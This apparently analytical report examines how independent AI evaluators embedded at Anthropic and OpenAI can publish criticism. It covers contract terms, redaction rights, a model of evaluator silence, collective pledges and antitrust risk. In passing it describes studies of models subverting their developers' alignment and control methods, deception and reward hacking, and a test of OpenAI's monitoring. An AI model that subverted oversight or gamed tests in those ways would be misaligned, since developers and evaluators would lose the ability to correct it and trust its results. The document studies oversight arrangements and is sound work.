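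### Médecins Sans Frontières and the expulsions from Sudan

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical aid organization, relies less on fixed conditions and speaks out more readily. But Weissman recalls in *Silence Heals* that MSF's 1971 charter committed members to avoid public judgments, and that one founder argued that doctors who kept quiet would be allowed in. By 1978, MSF's leaders were prepared to decide case by case whether to inform the public of abuses that only MSF had witnessed. All its national sections dropped the confidentiality rule in 1992. *Communiquer, témoigner, résister* (2025) reports that in 1997 MSF called bearing witness an "integral complement" to medical action. MSF UK's *We speak out* says that MSF can do this in private or in public.

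Reactions to MSF's public statements varied widely. In September 1985, MSF campaigned against forced relocations in Ethiopia, where the government was giving food aid only to families that agreed to move. MSF estimated that at least 100,000 people had died during the transfers or soon after. It asked donors and other agencies to join its demand for a halt, but they didn't. Ethiopia expelled MSF a month later. In Bosnia, one of MSF's leaders publicly called for war on the Serb nationalists, yet Weissman found no apparent direct reprisals from the Serb militias. MSF still had to negotiate with them to stay in the region.

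In Darfur, a region of Sudan, publicity helped aid workers get in. MSF had only about a dozen people there in early 2004 and was preparing to speak out when the UN's humanitarian coordinator for Sudan did so first. Weissman credits the international pressure that followed with helping to reduce the violence and open the region to relief. By the end of the year, MSF had more than 200 foreign volunteers there, serving about 600,000 people. In the model, q was negative because public criticism made access more likely, although MSF benefited from a risk that the UN coordinator took.

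Five years later, Sudan expelled many of the agencies. On March 4, 2009, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for President Omar al-Bashir over crimes in Darfur. Within hours, Sudan had sent ten international agencies letters revoking their licenses, according to Human Rights Watch. It expelled three more in the following days. The government accused the agencies of spying for the court and called its decision irrevocable, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan says decision to expel aid groups is irrevocable* (2009).

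Kleinman reports that before they were expelled, the 13 agencies had provided health care to 1.5 million people and clean water to 1.16 million. In mid-April, about 460,000 people still had no access to health care. Yet two months after the expulsions, he was discussing the terms on which the agencies might return, so aid workers hadn't accepted that the decision was "irrevocable." MSF returned to Ethiopia at some point after 1985, but by the time Weissman wrote his history, Ethiopia was among the countries that required MSF to keep strict confidentiality.

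Silence may not have protected the agencies in Sudan anyway. Reeves (2009), in *Khartoum's expulsion of humanitarian organizations*, argues that the warrant was more a pretext than a cause, because senior officials had wanted international agencies out for years. If he is right, q was much smaller than the timing suggests. Sudan expelled both the Dutch and French sections of MSF even though their public statements differed, which offers some support for his argument. The Dutch section had published a report on more than 500 cases of sexual violence and demanded an end to impunity. The French section had publicly disputed the claim that Sudan was committing genocide, although it also published evidence of mass killing.

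Whatever the true cause, the expulsions frightened the rest of the movement. Weissman says that MSF afterwards became more hesitant than ever to speak about the crises in which it worked. So one government's reprisal affected what MSF said elsewhere, and a developer that shut out one prominent evaluator could probably make other evaluators more hesitant to speak.

The comparison between aid agencies and AI evaluators has limits. Patients lose care as soon as a clinic closes, but nobody is hurt immediately when an evaluator loses access to a model. This suggests that evaluators should be more willing to speak out than aid agencies. But aid workers usually condemn abuses that have already happened, whereas an evaluator may have to oppose a release over harm that hasn't happened yet, with weaker evidence and a greater chance of being wrong.

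### What a written threshold can settle

An AI evaluator could write a rule that it will publicly oppose a model's release if its tests show that the model has a specified dangerous ability and the developer hasn't added adequate safeguards by a stated date. The rule would stop the evaluator from repeatedly putting off its objection until the next model. It would also protect the researcher who has to raise the matter, who could point to the rule rather than seem to be picking a fight.

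Publishing conditions for speaking out would also make an evaluator's silence a little easier to interpret. The ICRC sometimes announces that its talks are going badly so that people don't mistake its silence for approval. An evaluator could similarly explain that its silence means only that a model hasn't met the published conditions. Developers would still be tempted to advertise any such model as safe.

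Copying the ICRC's conditions word for word would be a mistake, because a rule that waits for repeated violations is too slow for a disaster that might happen only once. The fourth condition is harder to improve on. It requires the ICRC to weigh the long-term interests of the people affected as well as their short-term interests, and those presumably include its own future access to them. The rule therefore doesn't settle the choice between speaking now and protecting access. The ICRC also says its responsibility is greater when it witnesses particularly serious events that the public doesn't know about, which fits the situation of an evaluator testing an unreleased model fairly well.

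An evaluator could drop that condition and promise to speak whenever the factual ones hold, but the facts may be in dispute. Cotra points out that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure a model's tendency to resist human control, so an evaluator and a developer could honestly disagree about whether the same results meet the conditions. A developer could also avoid triggering the rule by keeping the relevant question out of scope or by giving the evaluator too few days to answer it. The evaluator would therefore need to say in advance what it will do when it can't tell whether the conditions hold. For example, it could announce that the developer didn't give it enough access to judge.

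## Can a contract protect the right to publish criticism?

An evaluator can follow its own rule about when to speak only if its confidentiality agreement with the developer leaves it free to publish. Otherwise the developer decides which findings become public. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an AI safety nonprofit, OpenAI answered that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant," which leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant. A publication right, which lets the evaluator publish findings without the developer's approval, gives that judgment to the evaluator. In autumn 2026, evaluators negotiated over publication rights with Anthropic and OpenAI and got noticeably different terms.

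### What the clauses do

A developer has the most control over a report when it must approve the text. It can then block publication for any reason, including embarrassment, or insist on changes to the wording first. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had this power over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said this was because it had received sensitive information. A developer with only a right to comment can point out mistakes in a draft but can't stop the evaluator from publishing it. METR sent the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report a draft on roughly those terms.

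Whether a right to redact is much weaker than a right to approve depends on the permitted grounds. An embedded evaluator works mostly with non-public information, so a developer that may redact anything non-public can remove almost any of the evidence. A short list of categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, gives the developer much less discretion. Some contracts also forbid redacting a finding merely because it is unfavorable. This rules out the most blatant demands, but an embarrassing fact from inside a company is usually confidential too, so the developer can usually cite confidentiality instead.

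If the evaluator is allowed to say that material was redacted, without revealing what it was, the developer has some reason not to cut too much. Readers can also distinguish a claim that never had good evidence from one whose evidence the developer removed. But they still don't see the evidence, and the evaluator has to be willing to complain about a company it hopes to work with again.

Clauses about who takes part in an evaluation matter as much as clauses about the text of the report. A developer with the right to approve the evaluator's staff can keep out someone with a conflict of interest, but it could also keep out a tough critic. If the developer also chooses whom the evaluator interviews, the evaluator may never speak to an engineer who knows what went wrong.

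The contract's length and its terms for termination and renewal determine how exposed the evaluator is after it publishes. If the right to publish ends with the contract, a developer could stop an unfavorable report by ending the contract early. If the contract has no renewal terms, the developer can let it expire.

### The September pledges and the October talks

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to slow progress, with embedded evaluators as the first step. He said the evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control," according to Reuters. The same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence." It also wanted the parties to agree on scope and access before testing, and it wanted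 developers to be able to protect sensitive information.

These were public promises, not contracts. The White House accord that both companies signed at the end of the month made independent evaluation one of its four safety measures, but the one-page text didn't specify how the reviews should work either.

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both measures would make dissent harder, because an engineer is less likely to describe a safety problem while a colleague listens, and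 an evaluator whose staff can work with only one developer loses more if that developer drops it.

Developers have good reason to fear leaks, especially if they are preparing to go public at very high valuations. But a trade secret can also be evidence an evaluator needs. For example, details of how a developer trained a model are valuable to competitors and may also explain why the model misbehaves. OpenAI removed some information of this kind from the report on the Hugging Face attack.

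Both companies disputed parts of Reuters' account. Anthropic said it didn't describe all of its discussions. It said that in current talks with evaluators it already knew, it had made clear that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, Anthropic kept the right to approve reports while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

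These replies don't contradict the anonymous sources. Anthropic was describing its current position, and one source said the company's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by October 8. OpenAI denied wanting approval of the *full* text, which leaves open how much of the evidence it wanted to control. If OpenAI keeps to that position, it is a real improvement on June, when METR needed OpenAI's approval for a blog post. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind developers already use, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

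On October 14, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. By then, more than 200 researchers had signed a letter with similar demands. Anthropic announced its terms on October 15.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic plans to give evaluators different publication rights depending on their tier, Reuters reported. An entry-tier evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle-tier evaluator gets more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may publicly challenge. Top-tier evaluators have similar publication rights and also get employee-like access.

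METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's own practices. According to the French technology site Clubic, Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR's six researchers as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

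METR accepted some limits in return. Its team can't see customer data or legally privileged material. Anthropic also withholds model architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The team works in isolation from the rest of METR. Even researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see its work, so most of METR's staff won't be able to check the evidence behind METR's report.

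METR's terms at Anthropic are the best any evaluator is known to have. The permission to write about the company's practices is especially useful because it lets METR criticize how Anthropic handles a risk even when the model has done nothing alarming. But Anthropic can still remove important evidence, as it did from METR's study of AI research.

SecureBio has much weaker protection. It is in the entry tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, having already published a pilot review of the previous report. Once the new review is finished, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights. During the review, Anthropic therefore controls both whether the review is published and whether SecureBio moves up a tier.

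Anthropic wants to know whether new partners can keep secrets and are skilled enough before it trusts them with more. That is a fair reason to start with limited access, but a weaker reason to require that Anthropic approve their text. In the middle tier, Anthropic relies on redactions alone to protect its secrets, and it could do the same for an evaluator that sees less. Requiring approval would also let Anthropic stop a conclusion it thinks is wrong. A newcomer may well misread a result, but a right to comment would let Anthropic point that out before publication.

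Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike the banks, Anthropic picks its own evaluators. Some critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubt METR's independence because Anthropic has ties to the AI safety movement that METR came from. Protecting METR's right to publish criticism doesn't resolve that objection, because METR could publish freely and still be the wrong organization for the job.

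### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI negotiated separate projects with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire rather than setting up general tiers. It announced the projects on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro, assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models, and talk to the researchers responsible for them, depending on the project.

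Apollo's project is the most ambitious in scope. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, as described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will test four claims about subversion, which here means a model working against the methods its developers use to align or control it:

- Training did not encourage subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
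- Models have not attempted it while in use inside OpenAI.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo can examine reinforcement learning runs, along with the available records of the model's reasoning and rewards, and can query versions of the model saved during training. But its access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold data because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the data is unfavorable.

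Apollo will publish one report on training and one on the other three claims. Both will list the questions it couldn't assess. Its terms, quoted by thezvi, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and whether readers can still judge them.

The most unusual term bars Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs or if OpenAI attests to it. If Apollo can't get the logs and OpenAI won't attest, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI declined an attestation and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

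There is a sensible reason for such a rule. People misremember things and speak loosely, and an evaluator shouldn't accuse a company because of one remark over lunch. But when the evaluator can't prove an employee's bad news another way, the rule also requires the company to confirm it.

OpenAI also decides which employees are on the approved list, though Apollo can suggest names. If someone outside the list contacts the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, Boise State Public Radio reported. An engineer who isn't on the list therefore can't raise a concern with Apollo in confidence. That would deter people at any company, and OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers in a dispute that involved contact with outsiders.

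Transluce has the shortest stated term. Its staff were due to begin six weeks of work in early December 2026, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

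Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information," a very broad category. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. As the two organizations describe their rights, this is slightly weaker than Apollo's. If a redaction removes the evidence for a conclusion but does not change the conclusion itself, Apollo can tell readers that they can no longer check it, but Transluce's wording doesn't clearly cover that case.

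The other restriction matters more for public dissent. Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about models that OpenAI has already released. So even if Transluce concluded from its tests that an unreleased model was dangerous, it could not use the results to oppose the launch publicly.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers can't use a redaction to keep a finding from the committee. If executives don't resolve a dispute about access or redactions, Transluce can take it to the committee. Transluce will also publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it, which should make a narrow scope easier to see.

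Of the other two projects, METR's study of one large training run will use saved versions of the model, records of its training and tests, and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's work, by contrast, is meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. The newsletter also relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had turned it down.

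The table compares the six arrangements, mostly as the parties themselves have described them.

| Agreement | What the evaluator examines | Publication terms | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices, with near-employee access for six people | No approval needed; narrow redactions, which METR may publicly contest | METR is already in the top tier |
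| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve | Anthropic will consider wider access and publication rights |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion, with six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI may redact evidence, and Apollo may explain the effect | Apollo hopes for broader access and disclosure |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behavior in one training run | OpenAI's stated general practice: it redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose major redactions | A test of OpenAI's monitoring, if the two agree on its scope |
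| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's alignment tests, for six weeks | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI may redact; no results on internal-only models | About eight more weeks in early 2027, with details unsettled |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire will publish some of its findings | More findings as the work continues |

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

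Altman had promised employee-like access, but Transluce says its own access "is not comparable" to that. This statement is stronger evidence than a critic's complaint because Transluce had reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI when it wrote the announcement.

Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said that only two of the four assessors seemed really allowed to talk to employees. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor. METR's own standard, published in October, is that an outside team studying an unreleased model should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

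Perhaps the most serious criticism, from the newsletter thezvi, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR can write about this at Anthropic. At OpenAI, an assessor could have full control of its report and still have nothing to say on the subject, because the agreed project doesn't cover it.

The three researchers whom OpenAI had fired argued that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide whatever it wants. Mikita Balesni recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week at OpenAI. He asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Altman had already promised the access in public. All three researchers had a dispute with the company, but Balesni's account fits what Reuters heard about the October talks.

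OpenAI says this is only a first phase. It told Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Starting small limits the harm if an evaluator or a security procedure turns out to be unreliable. An assessor with four precise claims to test is also more likely to reach a clear answer in a few months than one with an open-ended assignment. Anthropic also starts its newer partners on limited terms.

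That argument works better for new partners than for old ones. Apollo has done several studies with OpenAI, and METR first tested an OpenAI model in 2023. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before Anthropic gave it the widest access the company offers. OpenAI gave METR one training run, although OpenAI had just let METR spend weeks attacking its monitoring system.

The follow-up with Transluce will be a good test of whether OpenAI means what it says about a first phase. The two have said they intend to cover more models in early 2027 and to look at how test results inform OpenAI's release decisions. If that happens on the terms described, the criticism of the six-week pilot will seem a little premature. But their stated intention doesn't oblige them to follow through, and as of late November 2026 neither had announced final terms.

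### What happens when the contract ends

A publication right protects the report an evaluator is writing now, but it doesn't guarantee the evaluator another contract. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost."

Transluce will probably feel this pressure soon. The six weeks starting in early December end in mid-January, and the follow-up is planned for early 2027. Transluce may therefore have to write its first report on OpenAI while negotiating the second project with the company. It can legally publish harsh criticism, subject to the redactions and the ban on internal-only models, but OpenAI is also free not to continue.

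A developer can also let a relationship lapse without refusing anything. METR's second assessment at OpenAI depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope. OpenAI could keep proposing a scope that METR finds too narrow. Outsiders would see only a delay, which they couldn't distinguish from one caused by honest disagreement about a difficult project.

The simple model of speaking out shows how much a longer contract could help. With its starting values, a warning has to be worth more than 2. A right to publish the current report doesn't change this threshold, because the developer can still decline to renew. Now suppose the contract guarantees that the developer won't withdraw access to its next *n* models, whatever the evaluator publishes. Those evaluations are no longer at risk, and the threshold becomes

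q × v × gⁿ⁺¹/(1−g).

Each guaranteed model multiplies the threshold by g, which is 0.8. With two models guaranteed, the threshold falls to 1.28, so the evaluator still stays silent about a warning worth 1.2. With three, it falls to about 1.02, and the evaluator speaks.

The guarantee helps an evaluator less when its relationship with the developer is secure. If g is 0.9, the threshold is 4.5 without a guarantee, and the contract would have to cover 13 models before a warning with a value of 1.2 was worth publishing. Developers are unlikely to sign such a contract. Nobody has announced one that guarantees access to even one further model regardless of what the evaluator publishes.

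Some smaller changes seem more realistic. A contract could state that the right to publish survives termination, so that a developer couldn't block publication by ending the work early. It could also let the evaluator announce that its access has ended and publish the developer's reasons. Dropping a critic quietly would then be harder, though the developer could still give a bland reason, and readers would have to decide whether to believe it.

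OpenAI could also take the renewal decision away from the managers whose work the evaluator has criticized. The Safety and Security Committee is an obvious candidate to make it, since the committee will already have Transluce's unredacted report and can hear Transluce's complaints. The committee is still part of OpenAI's governing structure, so this would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it.

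Even good clauses are hard to enforce. A nonprofit that sued OpenAI for breach of contract would face a far richer opponent and would probably end the relationship it was trying to save. In practice it would rely on publicity, which works better if the terms are already public, as Transluce's largely are. An evaluator may also fail to get a clause guaranteeing future access, because the developer can sign with a rival that doesn't insist on one.

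## Can evaluators make dissent safer by acting together?

An evaluator that holds out for strong contract terms can lose the work to a rival that accepts weaker ones. Rivals also let a developer punish a critic without losing much. If a developer stops inviting METR and another respected group agrees to test the next model, the developer can still advertise outside testing. If nobody respected would take METR's place, the developer would have to tolerate METR's criticism or go without a credible review.

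Evaluators could agree on minimum terms to ask for before testing a model, or publish findings jointly so that a developer couldn't single out one author. They could also disclose publicly whenever a developer refuses them access, or pledge not to replace a colleague whom a developer has dropped for criticism. So far they have mostly worked on minimum terms, and no evaluator appears to have made such a pledge.

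### The AEF-1 standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1. Transluce's *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. The standard covers independence, access and transparency. Its authors include Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and Samira Nedungadi, according to the references in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). They work at Transluce, METR and SecureBio, the three organizations that the forum names as early adopters.

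An evaluator that uses AEF-1 fills in the checklist for its own report. One condition is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The evaluator must also disclose conflicts of interest, such as shares held by the developer or a competitor, and state whether any of its staff on the project work for either.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out gaps in those questions. One person on METR's study of AI research at Anthropic had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist covered only simultaneous employment, so the recorded answer was "No." Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, so METR was more open than the checklist required. He also notes that a former OpenAI employee worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which the checklist did not show. Medical journals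 commonly ask about ties from the past few years as well as current ones.

His objection about future access is more relevant to dissent. The checklist wouldn't reveal whether an evaluator went easy on a developer for fear of not being invited back. Adding a question about this probably wouldn't help much, because almost every evaluator hopes to be invited back, so the answers wouldn't help readers tell evaluators apart the way disclosing a shareholding does.

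Outsiders also have trouble checking whether an evaluation met the standard. When Adan and colleagues applied AEF-1 to real projects, they had to judge access and independence from outward signs because the contracts weren't public.

### The open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on September 18, six days after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Its terms would require more of developers than AEF-1's disclosure questions do. The table lists the main terms and the issues they leave unsettled.

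| Subject | What developers should do | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Match the access of their own highly privileged employees, including systems, data, offices and one-on-one talks with staff; customers' data is exempt | Who decides which systems are relevant |
| Publication | Leave evaluators full editorial control and let them release findings and evidence | Who decides that an interest is "critical" enough for a redaction |
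| Redaction | Limit it in time, and to intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security and public safety | How long a developer may take |
| Retaliation | Shield evaluators from it when they reach unflattering conclusions, with protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues | Whether failing to invite an evaluator back counts |
| Independence | Choose evaluators that developers don't own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, and whose pay doesn't depend on the findings | How much other business is significant |

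The gap on retaliation is the most serious because a developer can punish an evaluator without suing, by leaving it out of the next round.

By October more than 200 people had signed the letter, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. They signed as individuals, so the letter doesn't bind their employers, and it has no means of enforcement. The forum wrote that such conditions should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced."

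The letter's signatories also asked for promises only from developers, and no signatory promised to turn down work on worse terms. Transluce's chief executive and its head of governance both signed, and two months later Transluce accepted an assessment at OpenAI with access that it described as not comparable to an employee's. Its choice is easy to defend, since a limited review may be better than none and Transluce was open about the limits. But a developer that saw this would reasonably treat the "minimum" conditions as negotiable.

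### METR's October proposals

METR's October 14 proposals covered access, interviews, publication and redactions. Mother Jones reported that, under the proposals, outside researchers would ideally be able to use training code and the company's simulation tools as an employee could. The aim was to understand the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents.

Anthropic announced its terms for METR the next day, so publishing the proposals can't have changed those terms much, though METR had presumably made the same points in private. The proposals were more clearly useful in OpenAI's case, because when OpenAI gave METR a narrower assignment in November, readers could compare it with what METR had asked for.

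Apollo Research had meanwhile published a third set of terms, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), on September 30. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims made by developers. Apollo hoped that both developers and other evaluators would adopt the design, which it called a minimal starting point. OpenAI later gave Apollo four such claims to test, but didn't let METR conduct its broad survey. That may be entirely because it is easier to set limits on a claim than on a survey. Still, when evaluators publish separate proposals, a developer can pick the one it likes best.

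### How a no-replacement pledge would work

Suppose a developer needs reviews from two credible evaluators before each release, and four exist: A, B, C and D. A opposes a release, and the developer stops working with A. B, C and D are still available, one more than the developer needs, so it loses nothing by punishing A.

Now suppose A, B and C have pledged to refuse new work from any developer that drops one of them for criticism. After the developer drops A, only D is still willing to work with it. The developer has to take A back, launch with one credible review instead of two, or persuade B and C that it dropped A for a different reason.

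A weaker pledge, in which B and C promised only not to take over A's project, wouldn't achieve this. Suppose B was already the developer's other evaluator. B would continue its own review, D would replace A, and the developer would still get its two reviews. To protect A, the others have to give up work of their own.

If there are N credible evaluators and the developer needs k of them, the pledge leaves the developer with too few when more than N − k evaluators, including the critic, sign it. If there are four evaluators and the developer needs two, three must sign. If a commercial firm then enters the market and doesn't sign, all four of the original evaluators must.

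| Credible evaluators | Signatories, including the critic | Still willing after the developer drops the critic | Can the developer fill two places? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | No |
| 5, including a new commercial firm | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 5, including a new commercial firm | 4 | 1 | No |

The pledge also exposes more evaluators to punishment. In the earlier model, an evaluator who spoke out had a 0.5 chance of permanently losing four future evaluations, an expected loss of 0.5 × 4 = 2. Suppose the pledge deters the developer enough to cut that chance to 0.2. A's expected loss falls to 0.8, so A will publish a warning worth 1.2. But if the developer excludes A anyway and the break is permanent, B and C lose their access too. The combined expected loss for all three is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4, which is more than A's expected loss without the pledge and twice what the warning is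 worth.

On these numbers, the pledge reduces the total expected loss only if it cuts the chance of exclusion by more than two thirds. A warning worth 1.2 justifies the risk to all three evaluators only if that chance is below 0.1. A pledge that deters developers only moderately could therefore be worse than none, because it would encourage A to risk the other two evaluators' access. The pledge looks better if breaks are temporary, which they might well be if the developer can't launch credibly without these evaluators.

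### When a new firm enters

Accenture, a commercial entrant, is already Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, through its AI business Faculty. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. With that much money, Accenture can hire a large team quickly. It also has more to lose than METR from joining a refusal, because a dispute over an evaluation could damage its other business with Anthropic.

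Accenture's joint business with Anthropic seems to conflict with the letter's condition on independence, but that matters only if the developer's audience doesn't consider Accenture a credible substitute. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. The White House accord asks developers to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator," as NPR quoted it, but doesn't define "independent." So a developer that cared only about complying with the accord could probably replace a critic more easily than one that wanted to convince other researchers.

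A government safety institute could unintentionally have the same effect. UK AISI exists to test frontier models and is unlikely to stop because a developer has fallen out with Apollo. If the developer's audience accepts UK AISI's work as a substitute, the developer still has an evaluator that a pledge among nonprofits doesn't cover.

### Specialists and rivals

Unlike in the example, the four evaluators mostly can't replace one another. A promise by Goodfire not to replace SecureBio's biologists would mean very little, because Goodfire couldn't do their work anyway. Being hard to replace gives specialists some protection, but a developer may decide to go without a particular specialty for one release. To protect SecureBio, evaluators in other fields would have to stop their own work over a dispute about biology that they might not be able to judge.

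Evaluators also compete for access. METR is the only evaluator in Anthropic's top tier, so it would give up more than any other by joining a refusal. SecureBio is in the entry tier and could benefit from a vacancy higher up, even if its staff thought the vacancy was unjust. OpenAI's terms differ between assessors, so an evaluator that is satisfied with its own terms has less reason to risk them over another evaluator's.

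Each evaluator's contract could entitle it to any better publication terms the developer gives another evaluator. That would make it harder for the developer to divide them. But the developer would then have to offer METR's terms to evaluators it trusts less, so it might concede less to METR.

### Comparing notes under confidentiality

To act together, evaluators need to know how a developer has treated each of them, but their confidentiality agreements often prevent this. Under METR's rules, for instance, even saying that METR lacks access counts as a leak. If a developer gave one evaluator two weeks of access and another four days, the two might never find out about the difference.

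In its letter, the forum asks for openness about "the nature of their access, and the broader terms of the evaluation," which would help here if developers accepted the request. A neutral body could also collect figures in confidence and publish totals, but there are so few evaluators and developers that readers could often guess which ones the totals covered.

Public notice of refused access works best as a routine. If only an aggrieved evaluator announces a refusal, it looks like a complaint, and the developer may resent it. Evaluators can disclose refusals without confrontation if they all publish what they asked for and what they got, as Transluce plans to do for its work at OpenAI.

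Joint findings need even more sharing, because each author has to see enough of the evidence to endorse the conclusion. METR and Redwood managed this at OpenAI, where their researchers worked as one team. Separate organizations with separate contracts would find it harder. They might also settle on the mildest wording they could all accept, so the report would be safer to publish partly because its claims were weaker. The letter's approach is better, because it asks developers to let evaluators explain how their conclusions differ.

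### Could a pledge break competition law?

A collective refusal to work for a developer might be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among competitors not to deal with a customer can violate it, even if the competitors are nonprofits. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against about 100 Washington lawyers who had stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers argued that better pay would give poor defendants better lawyers. The Court held that the boycott was illegal whether or not that was true.

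Evaluators would presumably argue that their refusal protected the public from dangerous models. Engineers tried a similar defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Their society had barred members from competing on price because it said low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court rejected this as a reason to suppress competition.

Evaluators would have a better case than the lawyers or engineers insofar as they weren't trying to raise their own pay. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Court protected a peaceful boycott of white-owned stores in Mississippi by Black residents demanding equal treatment. It later declined to protect the Washington lawyers, who stood to gain financially. METR looks more like the residents in this respect because it takes no money from developers, though access to models is still valuable to it. A commercial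 evaluator that signed the pledge would look more like the lawyers. No court appears to have ruled on such a pledge among AI evaluators, and it is hard to predict what one would decide.

The legal risk depends on what evaluators agree to. Publishing AEF-1 and leaving each evaluator free to use it is probably much safer than agreeing to boycott a developer. An evaluator could also decide on its own not to replace a dismissed critic, and announce that decision. But if evaluators privately coordinated their announcements, a court might treat that as an agreement. Agreeing to keep a new commercial firm out of the market would be especially risky, even though such a firm would weaken the pledge most. EU and UK law also restrict anticompetitive agreements, so an international group would need legal advice in several jurisdictions.

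### Why developers might object

A pledge could protect flawed evaluations. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Alex Mallen of Redwood said it was very difficult to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of a test. With methods this immature, a developer may honestly believe that a critical report is wrong, and the developer may be right. If the evaluator's colleagues refused to work with the developer, the developer couldn't easily get a second opinion.

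Leaks are the other worry. If every developer accepted the letter's terms on access, the same few organizations could have staff with highly privileged access at several competing companies. Evaluators that shared information to detect unfair treatment would add to the risk. A developer would also have reason to be suspicious of who had joined a refusal. For example, Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, OpenAI could fairly object to Goodfire joining a boycott of OpenAI.

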